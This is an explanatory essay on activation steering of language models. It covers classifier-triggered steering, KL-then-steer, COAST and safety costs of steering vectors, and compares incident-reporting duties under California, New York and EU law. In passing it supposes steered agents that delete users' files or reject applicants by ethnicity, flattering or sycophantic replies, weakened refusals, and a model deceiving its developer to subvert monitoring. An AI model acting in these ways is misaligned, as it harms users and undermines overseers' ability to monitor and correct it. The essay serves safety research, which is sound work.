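In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) were early advocates of classifying each request and steering the model only on suspicious ones. They argued that most requests are harmless and that frequent retraining makes a product unstable for its users.

In one study, researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more cautious. At the strongest setting, the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 92% to 74%, but the model's score for helpful conversation also fell, from 6.53 to 4.67 out of 10. The researchers then tested two classifiers for deciding when to steer. A simple probe wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary requests, while a separate model, Llama Guard 2, flagged none. On a set of attacks and other risky requests, the probe flagged 67% and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70%, though some of those requests were not clearly harmful.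 Steering only the flagged requests left the model slightly easier to attack than steering every request, but much more helpful.

Because classifiers make mistakes, Stickland and colleagues also tried to make unnecessary steering less damaging. Their method, KL-then-steer, trains the model before anyone steers it in use. During training, they add steering vectors while the model answers ordinary questions, and penalise

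average of D(steered model's probabilities ‖ original model's probabilities)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The model learns to give its normal answers to ordinary questions despite the steering. It still responds to steering on attacks, because these look unlike the training questions. At the strongest setting, the retrained model resisted the attack equally well and scored 5.17 for helpfulness instead of 4.67. At a milder setting it scored 6.43, against 6.05 without the training.

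When steered against sycophancy, the same retrained model chose the answer a user had suggested 45% less often, and its accuracy improved. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it didn't measure warmth. Nobody appears to have adapted the method to the flattery clamp, but a lab could do so by including conversations with upset users in the training data, so that the model learned to keep its normal replies in them.

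Newer methods make the trigger more precise. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several that aim to make a model refuse harmful requests without affecting harmless ones:

- CAST reads the model's activations to decide whether to steer at all.
- AdaSteer adjusts the strength to the request.
- SafeSwitch uses a probe to turn on extra caution only when needed.
- AlphaSteer learns a change that depends on the input and is close to zero for harmless requests.

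*AlphaSteer* (2025) criticises earlier methods for relying on rules of thumb to balance safety and usefulness. Its method uses a null-space constraint instead. It multiplies the activations by a matrix chosen to give a result near zero for a sample of harmless requests, so steering leaves the activations for those requests almost unchanged. But the constraint protects only requests similar to those in the sample. If the sample contained no late-night messages from people in distress, steering could still change the model's replies to them.

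The lab could switch off the flattery clamp when a classifier detects distress. If the classifier caught 90% of the conversations in which the clamp does harm, the extra dismissive replies would fall from 4,000 to 400 a day, and those 400 would go mainly to people who hide their distress. This rule would also bring flattery back for users whose distress the classifier detected, some of whom may be most at risk from an assistant that agrees with everything they say. The lab would have to count harmful agreement in those conversations as well as dismissiveness.

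### Vectors with fewer side effects

A lab can also change the vector without changing the trigger. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a method that learns which direction within a steering vector weakens a model's safety, then removes it while trying to keep the intended effect. In earlier work cited by the paper, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicted how much safety the model would lose, although Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. Removing the refusal direction from the vector did not fully restore safety in that earlier work, so the newer method learns which direction to remove.

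Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, give a general formula for unintended change:

collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here h is the original activations and x the steered ones. Σ is a matrix, calculated from ordinary text, that records which directions in the activations are strongly active and which are active together, so a change in a heavily used direction counts as more damage than an equal change in one the model rarely uses. The method, COAST, keeps the activations at their original length, fixes how closely they must align with the target, and searches for the version with the least collateral damage.

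At equal steering success, COAST kept accuracy on standard tests up to 20% higher than the usual method of adding a vector, and it slowed the models by at most 4%. Most of the gain seems to come from keeping the activations' length fixed. Slerp, a simpler method that rotates the activations towards the target, also keeps their length fixed. Averaged over many steering strengths, the two methods' accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point in all four models. COAST's steering success was higher in three of the models, by about 2 points at most, so a lab could get much of the benefit from Slerp.

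In one model, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy on each of six tests. They varied the steering strength, so part of the correlation may only reflect that stronger steering increases the damage and lowers accuracy. The measure could also miss rare harm. Distressed conversations are a tiny part of ordinary text, so directions that matter mainly in those conversations would get little weight in Σ. The method allows a lab to calculate Σ from other text, such as conversations with upset users for the flattery clamp.

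### When the intervention is a safeguard

Switching off an intervention is a poor default when the intervention prevents something worse than its side effect. Suppose a clamp reduces dangerous advice about medicines from 5 to 1 in 100,000 conversations, but also makes the assistant dismissive as often as the flattery clamp does. Across 10 million conversations a day, removing the clamp would prevent 4,000 dismissive replies but allow 400 more dangerous answers. Removal would be right only if a dangerous answer were less than ten times as bad as a dismissive one, which few people would accept.

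The lab could instead apply the clamp only in medical conversations. If these made up 5% of traffic and a classifier caught 95% of them, about 20 of the 400 dangerous answers that the clamp prevents each day would return. The extra dismissive replies would fall from 4,000 a day to about 200 if they were spread evenly over all traffic. But they may be concentrated in medical conversations, because someone asking about an overdose is more likely than most to be in distress. In that case, the clamp would stay on for many of the people it hurts.

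Another option is to put a replacement in place before withdrawing the clamp. A second model could check answers about medicines before users see them, or an older model could answer those questions, much as Anthropic's visible fallback did for Claude Fable 5. The lab should compare how well the replacement and the clamp prevent the harm the clamp was meant to prevent, and what side effects each has. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the harm caused by withdrawing a steering safeguard.

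Before release, the lab can write down how it will respond to an alarm. For a clamp that changes the model's manner, the rule might be to switch it off and then investigate. For a safeguard, the rule might be to keep it on, start replays within hours and set a deadline for a replacement. Without such a rule, staff would have to weigh visible complaints against the dangerous answers the safeguard prevented, and the complaints are likely to seem more urgent.

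### Which side effects the law requires a lab to report

Most side effects of steering would fall below the legal thresholds for incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or from their theft or alteration
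- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a weapon the model helped to make. The developer has 15 days from discovery to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which follows the Californian law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours.

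The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. These include events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts.

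The table applies these definitions to possible side effects. No regulator appears to have ruled on a case involving steering.

| Side effect | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive replies with no serious consequences | No | No |
| A user in distress attempts suicide after a dismissive reply | Probably not | Probably, if the reply contributed |
| A steered agent rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity | No | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights |
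| A steered coding agent deletes a user's files | No | Only if the harm to property is serious |
| Weakened refusals help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack | Yes | Yes |

The laws differ most on the suicide attempt. It is a grave harm to one person, but falls far below California's threshold for catastrophe and doesn't fit the usual meaning of losing control of a model. In the EU, the duty would depend on whether the reply contributed to the attempt. A replay could show that the clamp made such a reply much more likely, but not how the reply affected the person. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, a company need only suspect that a causal link is reasonably likely, so it shouldn't wait for proof.

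A near miss may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 either. Suppose replays show that a steering vector makes a model answer requests about weapons that it would normally refuse, and the lab removes the vector before anyone is hurt. This would not count, because no harm has occurred and the model has not deceived its developer. For the same reason, a clamp that distorts a monitoring probe would not qualify as deception. Other developers using similar vectors would still benefit from hearing about both cases.

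These reporting duties would usually not apply to a company that steers a small open model, because training such a model takes far less computing power than the laws' thresholds. Thousands of dismissive replies a day, lower exam results and refusals of harmless requests would also go unreported unless a lab chose to publish them.
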